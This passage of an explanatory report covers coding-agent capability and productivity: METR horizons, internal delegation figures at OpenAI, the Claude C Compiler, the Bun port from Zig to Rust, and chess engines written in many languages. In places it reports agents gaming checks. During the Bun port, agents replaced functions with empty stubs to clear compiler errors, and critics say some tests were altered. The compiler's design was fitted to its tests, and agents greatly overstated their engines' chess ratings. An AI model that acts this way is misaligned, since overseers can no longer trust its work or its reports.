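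| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% | 4.0% | 17.7% |

The additions came from the real solution, so they showed agents where to look and also settled many design decisions. Some of the gain may also come from the names they supplied, because if a proposal leaves the name of a new function open, a test that calls the function by the developers' name will fail on an otherwise correct program. Even with this help, the best agent failed on two-thirds of the tasks, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

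These scores might still overstate how well the models would do on new work, because the proposals and the finished code are public and the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Why long horizons and low scores can both be right

A score of 14% and a horizon of a working week conflict less than they appear to. On the illustrative curve with a slope of 0.7, a model succeeds 14% of the time on tasks about six times as long as its 50% horizon. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, those tasks would take about 240 hours, or six working weeks. A developer could easily need that long to change thousands of lines across dozens of files in a compiler. The results also concern different models, since GPT-6 Astra was not among the six tested in LoLBench.

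METR's tasks also differ from real work in kind. They come with clear instructions and usually don't require knowledge of a particular large project. By METR's own account, they also need solutions that a program can score, involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses these differences to argue that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

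The objections correctly identify limits on what the horizon covers, but they do not explain the LoLBench results. LoLBench tasks are also scored automatically, involve no colleagues and let an agent make mistakes along the way. The benchmark adds a huge existing system and a description that leaves much of the design open, and these were enough to make the best agent fail 86 of 100 tasks.

The time a person needs for a task can also depend on how well they know the code or the field. A newcomer to OpenJDK may spend days finding out which files a change will affect, which a longstanding maintainer already knows. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's engineers 40 hours might then take such an expert only four.

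*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a software engineer's assessment of METR's paper, argues that the most important question about any month-long task is whether it has an oracle, a way to check that a solution is correct. If it does, the review predicts that some model will succeed half the time within five years, perhaps with better harnesses rather than a much larger model. LoLBench had final tests for judging a solution, but the agent had only the proposal and the old code, so it had to devise its own checks for the new behaviour.

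Naam argues that horizons on real company work are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Using data that the companies published about their own AI research, he estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high. If the companies count in experts' hours, the tenfold difference in speed could account for much of that gap, leaving a factor of three or four for the messiness of real work. The horizons would also be longer at a 50% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents there succeeded on 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours, so the company's 50% horizon is probably about two hours.

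## What coding agents have changed in working software teams

A software team can measure the effect of coding agents by the share of its code that AI writes, the tasks that agents finish without help, the changes that the team accepts into its product, or the software that it releases and people use. These measures can differ widely. For example, an agent might write a complete sales report feature for a shop, but a reviewer might reject it, or the team might accept it and the shop's owner might never use it.

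Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main code. A repository holds a project's code and its history. A release is a packaged version for users.

### The share of code that AI writes

The share of AI-written code depends heavily on where and how people count it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company that labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. The labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public work by 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found traces of AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. A search for traces misses code that a programmer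 copied from a chat window, while a company's label can cover a pull request that a person partly wrote. The company in the first study also gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

Even when it is accurate, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 900, the AI share is 90%, but the programmer is writing as much as before.

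Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic gives the example of Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The estimate measures a share of work rather than code, with each task weighted by the human working time it represents. Claude supplied some of the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure.

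### Tasks finished without help at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of its own research work. In the study, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI describes the successes as tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

OpenAI explained its basic method in September. An AI classifier examined the researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would need, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In that earlier study, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated the method for November, as Naam notes, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

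The classifier could be wrong in either direction, and outsiders cannot check it against the private sessions. One likely source of error is work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work:

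| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments come from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

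The most likely explanation for the spread is that some tasks require more things to go right at once. An agent that monitors a training run reads measurements and reports anomalies, usually without changing the system. Serving code has to produce correct answers, run fast and fit into a large existing system, so it can fail in many more ways. Launching a run takes less new code, but one wrong setting can ruin the run. If monitoring tasks are also shorter on average, their length explains part of the difference.

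Given this spread, changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise since March, as OpenAI itself warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and researchers assigned only these two kinds, increasing monitoring from a tenth of the tasks to four-tenths would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47% without the agents getting better at either. Changes in delegation could also hide some of the agents' improvement, as would the shift OpenAI saw in September, when researchers handed over more high-level and longer tasks.

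Whatever the true success rate, researchers there have changed how they work. By October, agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. More than two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at their daily peak. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model.

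However, running time and spending measure activity rather than output, and a preference does not measure output either. Researchers interviewed for the study still complained about "AI slop", poor generated work that they had to check closely before using it on a larger scale.

### From a slowdown to more merged changes

The best-known controlled experiment on AI coding tools found that they made programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It covered 246 tasks and 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude models. Developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. The blogger Dubach gives the confidence interval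 as 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools dated from February to June 2025. METR began a larger experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but in February 2026 it judged the data unreliable (METR, 2026). Many more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gained most from the tools stayed away, the experiment would underestimate the average gain.

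*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR believed that developers were gaining more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

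A study by He and colleagues avoided this problem by observing developers who had already started using AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company they studied set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

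AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before adopting AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI.

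On this basis, the main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the usage levels of April 2026. Only about 12% came when a developer first used the tools. The rest grew with accumulated use, and is harder to interpret because productive developers also accumulate use faster. Two stricter statistical methods gave average effects after adoption of 14% and 18%, with intervals that could not clearly rule out zero. He and colleagues think these methods attribute too much of the surge in early 2026 to the general trend. Their evidence that output rose is therefore stronger than their evidence for the size of the gain.

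The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They also worked only about one extra day a month. The number of pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, although the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code.

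The tools helped much more in new code than in old. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the METR trial, whose developers worked on mature projects they knew very well. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not fully explain the difference.

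At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, so tool fees per pull request rose roughly twelvefold. The company was close to a best case because it had an unlimited AI budget and many new repositories, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

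### Why releases grow less than code

A merged pull request may be in a repository that nobody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, through to release. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work unattended.

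| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Amdahl's law helps to explain why the figure in the last row is so small. It states that the part of the work a tool leaves alone limits the gain for the whole. Brooks's argument used the same formula to cap the gain from a better notation. The law is named after Gene Amdahl, who applied this reasoning to computers with several processors.

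Suppose coding is 40% of a team's work and agents make it 10 times as fast. The team is then 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10), or 1.56, times as fast. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, but the other 24 hours of specifying, testing, reviewing and meeting remain. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only 1.67 times as fast.

Agents can also add to the remaining work. If people need four more hours to write instructions and check the results, the job takes 29.6 hours and the speedup falls to 1.35 times. If they need more than 14.4 extra hours, the agent slows the team down. A tool that writes code very quickly can therefore still cause a slowdown like the one in METR's trial.

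Amdahl's law describes a team that does the same work in less time, but the GitHub developers also changed what they did, producing much more code for each release. To model this, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages, each combining human effort with the previous stage's output. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs at 0.25, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

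With equal weights for both inputs, chosen here for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the output of the earlier stage, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* alone raises *Y* by 21%. Making *X* unlimited raises it by only 26%, because there is too little human effort to turn the extra code into finished software. Doubling both inputs doubles *Y*.

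A release can contain one small repair or a year of work, so a count of releases does not show whether developers are putting more improvements into each one. The public GitHub data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

Demirer and colleagues examined how many new apps were released and how much people used them. The number of new apps has grown sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a milder increase on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. However, they found no rise on any of the four platforms in the total use of new apps during their first three months, and a growing share of these apps failed to reach even a modest audience. People have limited time to use apps, and better programming tools do not give them more. The extra apps may also be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data cannot separate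 these two explanations.

### Review as the next limit

Once agents write most of the code, people who check it can become the bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Scaled to 100 pull requests at the start, these figures give roughly the following:

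| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, going from reviewing about 19% of pull requests to 84%. People approved half of all pull requests without comment, about the same share as before.

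This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. Reversals of earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and decide that removing the change is the best remedy. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code can go unnoticed for much longer than the 14 days over which He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes.

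Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code is mixed. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before they had agents, so AI probably strengthened an existing habit of skipping review. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had received no outside review or comment.

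Better tools could relax this limit by producing code that needs less checking, or by checking it themselves. Automated review is already common, but an AI reviewer can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. A spelling correction on a web page is an easy candidate, but a change to how the shop accounts for refunds is a poor one because the code can pass every test and still record an April return in the wrong month.

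## Compilers, ports and new languages built with agents

People can leave more of the checking to machines when a good oracle already exists. Established programming languages have unusually good oracles, which is why some of the largest programs that agents have written are compilers and other language tools.

### Inside a compiler

Suppose the shop's stock program contains this line of C, because a pallet holds 60 crates of 12 bottles:

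```
bottles = pallets * 60 * 12;
```

Most compilers handle such a line with the following parts.

| Part | What it does | Result for this line |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Works out the structure of the text and rejects errors of form | A tree: multiply `pallets` by 60, multiply that by 12, store it in `bottles` |
| Intermediate representation | Holds the program in a simpler notation that suits any processor | t1 = pallets × 60; t2 = t1 × 12; bottles = t2 |
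| Optimiser | Rewrites this notation to make the program faster without changing its results | t1 = pallets × 720; bottles = t1 |
| Code generator | Translates it into instructions for one kind of processor | Load `pallets` into a register, multiply by 720, store the result |

An assembler then converts the instructions into the numbers the processor reads, and a linker joins the separately compiled files into one program. Compiler engineers can support another kind of processor by writing a new code generator and keeping the parser and most of the optimiser.

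C has a published standard and large test suites. It also has mature compilers such as GCC, so almost any C program can serve as a test. An agent can compile the stock program with both GCC and its own compiler and run the two versions. If one prints 720 bottles for a pallet and the other prints 72, the new compiler is almost certainly wrong, and nobody had to work out the right answer. The agents in LoLBench had no such reference for the behaviour they had to add.

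### The Claude C Compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes an experiment Nicholas Carlini ran at Anthropic, where he works. He had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents without internet access write a C compiler in Rust. He asked for an optimising compiler that could build the Linux kernel, and specified a few points of the design.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. After finishing, an agent merged its work into the shared code, and a script started a new session. No agent coordinated the others. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. For example, he kept test output to a few lines so it would not fill the context window.

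This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the kernel was one huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile a random selection of most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share of the files. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the group each time would find it in about ten builds. This method let different agents look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and these needed a further search.

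The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. It cost just under $20,000 at Anthropic's customer prices, or about 20 cents for each of the compiler's 100,000 lines. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis and the game Doom. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

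The new compiler still has serious limitations. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker were unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. On x86 processors, Linux starts in a 16-bit mode and allows 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The new compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it uses GCC for this part. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked.

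Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and now runs Modular, inspected the public code for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, with good design documents, and that the intermediate representation used concepts familiar from LLVM. He called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

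Lattner also found that several design choices were aimed at passing the tests, where a person would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suites, and thought its list of reported bugs confirmed this. This is a subtler way of fitting code to tests than the line that returned 870 for the shop's March total.

In his review, Lattner also qualified the claim that the agents started from scratch. They could not look anything up, but he concluded that Claude had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM in training and had in effect translated large parts of it into Rust. Lattner had learned from earlier compilers himself and saw nothing wrong with doing so, but he found nothing new in the design and argued that implementing known ideas is different from inventing them.

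### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Carlini's compiler was an experiment, but Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, had more than 22 million downloads a month when agents translated it from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes the work in detail. Anthropic had a strong interest in the result because it bought Bun in December 2025, Claude Code runs on Bun, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

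He made the move because Bun had many memory bugs. In Zig, the programmer has to make sure the program frees each piece of memory when it no longer needs it. If the programmer forgets, the program slowly fills the computer's memory. If the program frees the same piece twice, or uses it after freeing it, it can crash or corrupt data. Rust normally frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that could use memory after it has been freed. Programmers can suspend some of these checks inside blocks marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for preventing such errors themselves.

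Sumner wanted a close translation that kept the architecture, so his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours discussing the rules with Claude, which turned them into a porting guide. Agents also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others, working in separate contexts, checked it for mistakes, and another made the corrections.

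When the agents first compiled the translated code, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among 64 agents. Some of them got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. The agents then worked through failing commands and, after those, failing tests. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on either version of Bun. In the first two days of full test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

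The agents ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, and Sumner monitored them for most of that time. The port cost about $165,000 at customer prices, or 31 cents per original line. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which puts the agents' cost at $55,000 per engineer-year replaced. But he says Bun would never have paid for a manual rewrite, so the practical alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

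### How the port has held up

Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all platforms, yet by July his team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but had different meanings. In simplified form, one of them was:

```
Zig:   assert(add(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add(file) == expected)
```

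Zig runs the `add` in every build, but Rust removes the whole line, including the `add`, from release builds. As a result, a feature that refreshed web pages during development worked in testing and broke for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the Zig version had 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit.

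Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, attacked the whole method in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). The old code had passed the same test suite despite all its bugs, so he asked how passing it could justify trusting a million lines that people had not reviewed. The 19 faults support his objection. But the case for the port also rests on Rust's compiler, which checks for many memory errors that tests rarely trigger. Those checks are weaker in unsafe blocks. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks in May and judged that most could be removed. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still inside such blocks, many of them needed to call libraries written in C and C++.

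There is good evidence that the Rust version handles memory better. In Sumner's test, packaging the same project 2,000 times left the last Zig version using 6,745 megabytes and the Rust version 609. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reproduced a different leak. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds. Prisma also found that the Rust version could reconnect to a database after a pause that had reliably left earlier versions stuck.

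It is less clear how much of the improvement came from Rust. Bun's program file became about a fifth smaller on Linux and Windows, but much of that reduction came from optimisations made after the port. Kelley argued that the team could have made these optimisations in Zig, and that Zig had long supported the technique that Sumner credited with a 2–5% gain in speed. Piirainen suggested in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that Bun should have put the same AI-assisted effort into improving the Zig code. Nobody has tested that alternative, though Sumner reports that his team abandoned an earlier attempt to fix the packaging leak in Zig, partly because the language has no automatic clean-up.

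Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said that the port had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but this doesn't address whether any were altered.

Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July, but it appeared on 20 August, more than three months after the agents finished. By then, Piirainen had counted over 5,000 open pull requests, and Sumner said that most of Bun's pull requests came from "Claude prompting Claude".

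Bun (2026) announced more than 2,900 fixed issues in that release, but the figure covers everything since version 1.3.0, including work on the Zig code. A narrower count from July gives 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version but not in the new one. Updates in September and October fixed 202 and 166 more issues. These numbers could reflect many faults, fast repairs or both, and they do not show whether the Rust version has fewer bugs overall. The October update also added a TypeScript type checker, ported from an existing one written in Go, which passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*).

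### Cursed, Elo and Cutlet

A new language has no reference compiler, so its author has to decide what correct behaviour is. In 2025 Geoffrey Huntley, the programmer who had put an agent in a loop with a short script, asked Claude for a language like Go with its keywords replaced by young people's slang. In the resulting language, Cursed, a function begins with `slay`. Huntley ran the loop for three months, by his account, but made very few of these decisions because most of the language's behaviour came from Go. Cursed was largely a joke and a demonstration of the method.

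Bernard Lambeau, an experienced developer, took a larger part in designing Elo, which he built with Claude Code and made public by early 2026. Elo is a small language for calculations on data, intended for people who work in tools that require little programming. Its compiler produces JavaScript, Ruby or SQL. Anyone designing such a language has to reconcile differences between the targets. For example, if a month has no French orders, their total is 0 in Python but NULL in SQL.

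Ankur Sethi built Cutlet as a personal experiment over about four weeks in early 2026. He chose the features, and Claude Code wrote all the code. Sethi relied on tests instead of reading it. None of these three languages has become widely used. All were meant for people to write programs in, whereas NanoLang's creator intended it for language models.

### What it now costs to implement a language

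For a language with a good oracle, agents can produce a working first compiler for tens of thousands of dollars. The prices of 20 and 31 cents per line leave out the supervisor's time and the much larger investment in GCC and the test suites. Carlini's result also gives little indication of what a compiler good enough to replace GCC would cost, since he could not get the agents to close the remaining gaps. Bun's Rust rewrite is better evidence that agents can produce software fit for wide use, but it required a mature design to copy and months of further repair. A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objected that the price usually quoted leaves out the work still needed to make the translation natural Rust.

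It is harder to judge how much work agents save on a small new language. Students have long written simple compilers as coursework, so a basic implementation never took very much work for someone with the right training. Cutlet suggests that the author of such a language no longer has to write or even read the code. It does not show that agents can supply, with little human effort, the libraries, documentation and years of maintenance that a widely used language needs.

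Agents have also made it easier to move a project to another language. Mitchell Hashimoto, a programmer quoted by Willison, concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. This applies mainly to projects whose tests do not depend on the project's language. If Bun's tests had been written in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have carried the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

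## How the programming language affects what agents can build

If agents can move a project to another language in a week or two, a team no longer has to stay with the language its programmers know best. The choice of language may still affect how well the program works and how much the agents' work costs. In 2026, several researchers tested this by giving agents the same tasks in different languages.

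### Chess engines in 17 languages

Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, studied chess engines, the programs that choose moves in computer chess. They are a convenient test because their oracles work for any language. The rules determine exactly how many sequences of legal moves can follow from a position. From the start of a game there are 20 possible first moves, and 400 sequences once the opponent has replied. An engine that counts 401 has a bug. An engine that follows the rules can then play opponents of known strength and earn an Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should score an average of

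1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

Between February and April 2026, Acher asked Claude Code and Codex to write chess engines in languages ranging from Python and Java to COBOL (an old business language), TeX (a typesetting language) and Brainfuck (a puzzle language with only eight commands). He never named an algorithm. In later prompts, he mostly reported errors or made general requests, such as "improve the Elo". A session ended when the engine could play full games and the agent had stopped making progress. The agents wrote 29 of the 34 engines from scratch. The other five came from special experiments, including one in which Codex first designed its own chess language, GAMBIT.

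The agents produced at least one working chess engine in every language. For several languages, including TeX, APL and Lean 4, Acher and Jézéquel found no earlier public engine of similar scope. For the Brainfuck engine, Claude Code wrote about 7,400 lines of Python that generated 5.6 megabytes of Brainfuck. Brainfuck cannot look up a square by its number, so each reference to the board became a choice among 64 cases and took up about 20 kilobytes.

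To compare playing strength, Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play the same five opponents under the same time limits. They also used games between the engines to rate the ones that lost every game against these opponents. The table covers the engines that agents wrote from scratch.

| Group | Languages | Rated engines | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, compiled | Java, Rust, C++, C | 9 | 1,402–2,096 |
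| Mainstream, interpreted | Ruby, Python | 4 | 1,346–1,753 |
| Academic and specialised | Why3, Rocq, Lean 4, Icon, APL | 6 | 686–1,618 |
| Legacy | Assembly, COBOL | 3 | 1,274–1,403 |
| Domain-specific | SQL | 1 | 523 |
| Puzzle | Brainfuck | 1 | 1,299 |

Five more engines have no rating. The two CSS engines run in a web browser and could not connect to the tournament software. One TeX engine and the second Brainfuck engine needed more than 30 seconds per move and lost on time. The other TeX engine lost every game.

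Acher and Jézéquel conclude that the language sets a loose upper limit on an engine's strength, because only Java and Rust engines were rated above 1,900. The evidence for this is fairly limited. Only two of the from-scratch engines exceeded that rating, and agents made nine attempts in the compiled mainstream languages but only one or two in most others. The best of nine attempts will usually beat the best of two. Faster engines were also not always stronger. The fastest C engine examined about 4.2 million positions per second, compared with about 42,000 for Python, yet both C engines had lower ratings than both Python engines.

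Two translations give better evidence. Codex translated the strongest Java engine into Rust and into COBOL. The Rust version reached 1,922 and the COBOL version 1,404, a gap at which the COBOL version would score about 5% against the Rust version. Both have the same design, so the gap must come from the language, the compiler, the quality of Codex's translation, or some combination of these. However, Codex made only one translation into each language.

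Costs varied even more than strength. At a standard price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a typical first version in a mainstream language cost about $2–30. Further improvement raised the total for some mainstream engines to about $115. Brainfuck and COBOL engines cost about $60–480 and took roughly 25 to 50 prompts. But one TeX engine cost $8 and the Icon engine $27, so unusual languages were not always expensive. Costs depended mainly on how often an agent had to play test games, find a fault and revise the code.

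### Inflated ratings and borrowed code

The agents tested their engines without being told how. Thirty of the 34 projects included matches against Stockfish, a very strong engine that can play at reduced strength. But most of the ratings the agents gave their engines were 200 to 1,100 points too high. In the worst case, Codex claimed 2,481 for an assembly engine that Acher and Jézéquel rated at 1,403.

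One problem was the small number of games. For *N* games with an average score of *s*, the standard error of the rating is roughly

400 / (ln 10 · √(*N* · *s*(1 − *s*)))

Agents typically played 10 to 30 games against each opponent. An even score over 20 games has a standard error of 78 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 150 points either way. But chance should make ratings too low as often as too high. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' tests for 11 engines, nine results came within 150 points of the original claim, and the new results still averaged 348 points above the external ratings. The bias therefore came from the method. Agents often allowed only a fraction of a second per move, and Stockfish's higher settings played well below their labels, such as about 2,050 at a nominal 2,400.

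These ratings also affected the engines, because agents used them to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. When Acher and Jézéquel restarted work on one C engine with two properly rated opponents, its rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798 for about $30. This was a single run, but it moved the engine from below both Python engines to above them without a change of language.

Some engines were also only partly written in the language Acher had asked for. When asked for a CSS engine, Codex used an existing Python library for the rules and moves, and used CSS only to display the board. One of the Rust engines also relied on a chess library for the rules and moves, which is normal practice in Rust but left the agent with only part of the engine to write. The rated Brainfuck engine kept some of its logic in Python, so its rating of 1,299 is not a pure Brainfuck result. By contrast, when Acher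 asked Claude Code whether the chess logic should just be written in Python, it argued for keeping the decisions in Brainfuck.

Acher and Jézéquel name six factors that rule out a causal ranking of the languages:

- how well the model knows the language
- chance differences between sessions
- the computer and compiler
- the budget
- the way the agent measured strength
- the features it added, because advanced search methods are often impractical in slow languages

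Separating them would take repeated sessions in each language with the same budget and tests. The study had one to three sessions per language.

### What the same problem costs in four languages

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*. "Tokenmaxxing" means spending as many tokens as possible to meet a company's targets for AI use, a practice they advise against. They gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a language common in research on compilers and proofs. The models could see and run all the tests, and each had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

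For four of the five models, accuracy differed by at most seven percentage points between languages. The exception was Gemma 4, which found a correct solution at some point for 62% of the problems in OCaml and 82–86% in the other languages. The number of output tokens varied much more between languages than accuracy did.

A few hard problems can use more tokens than all the easy ones together, so a simple average mostly reflects the hard ones. Wu and colleagues instead fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the language while giving each problem its own baseline:

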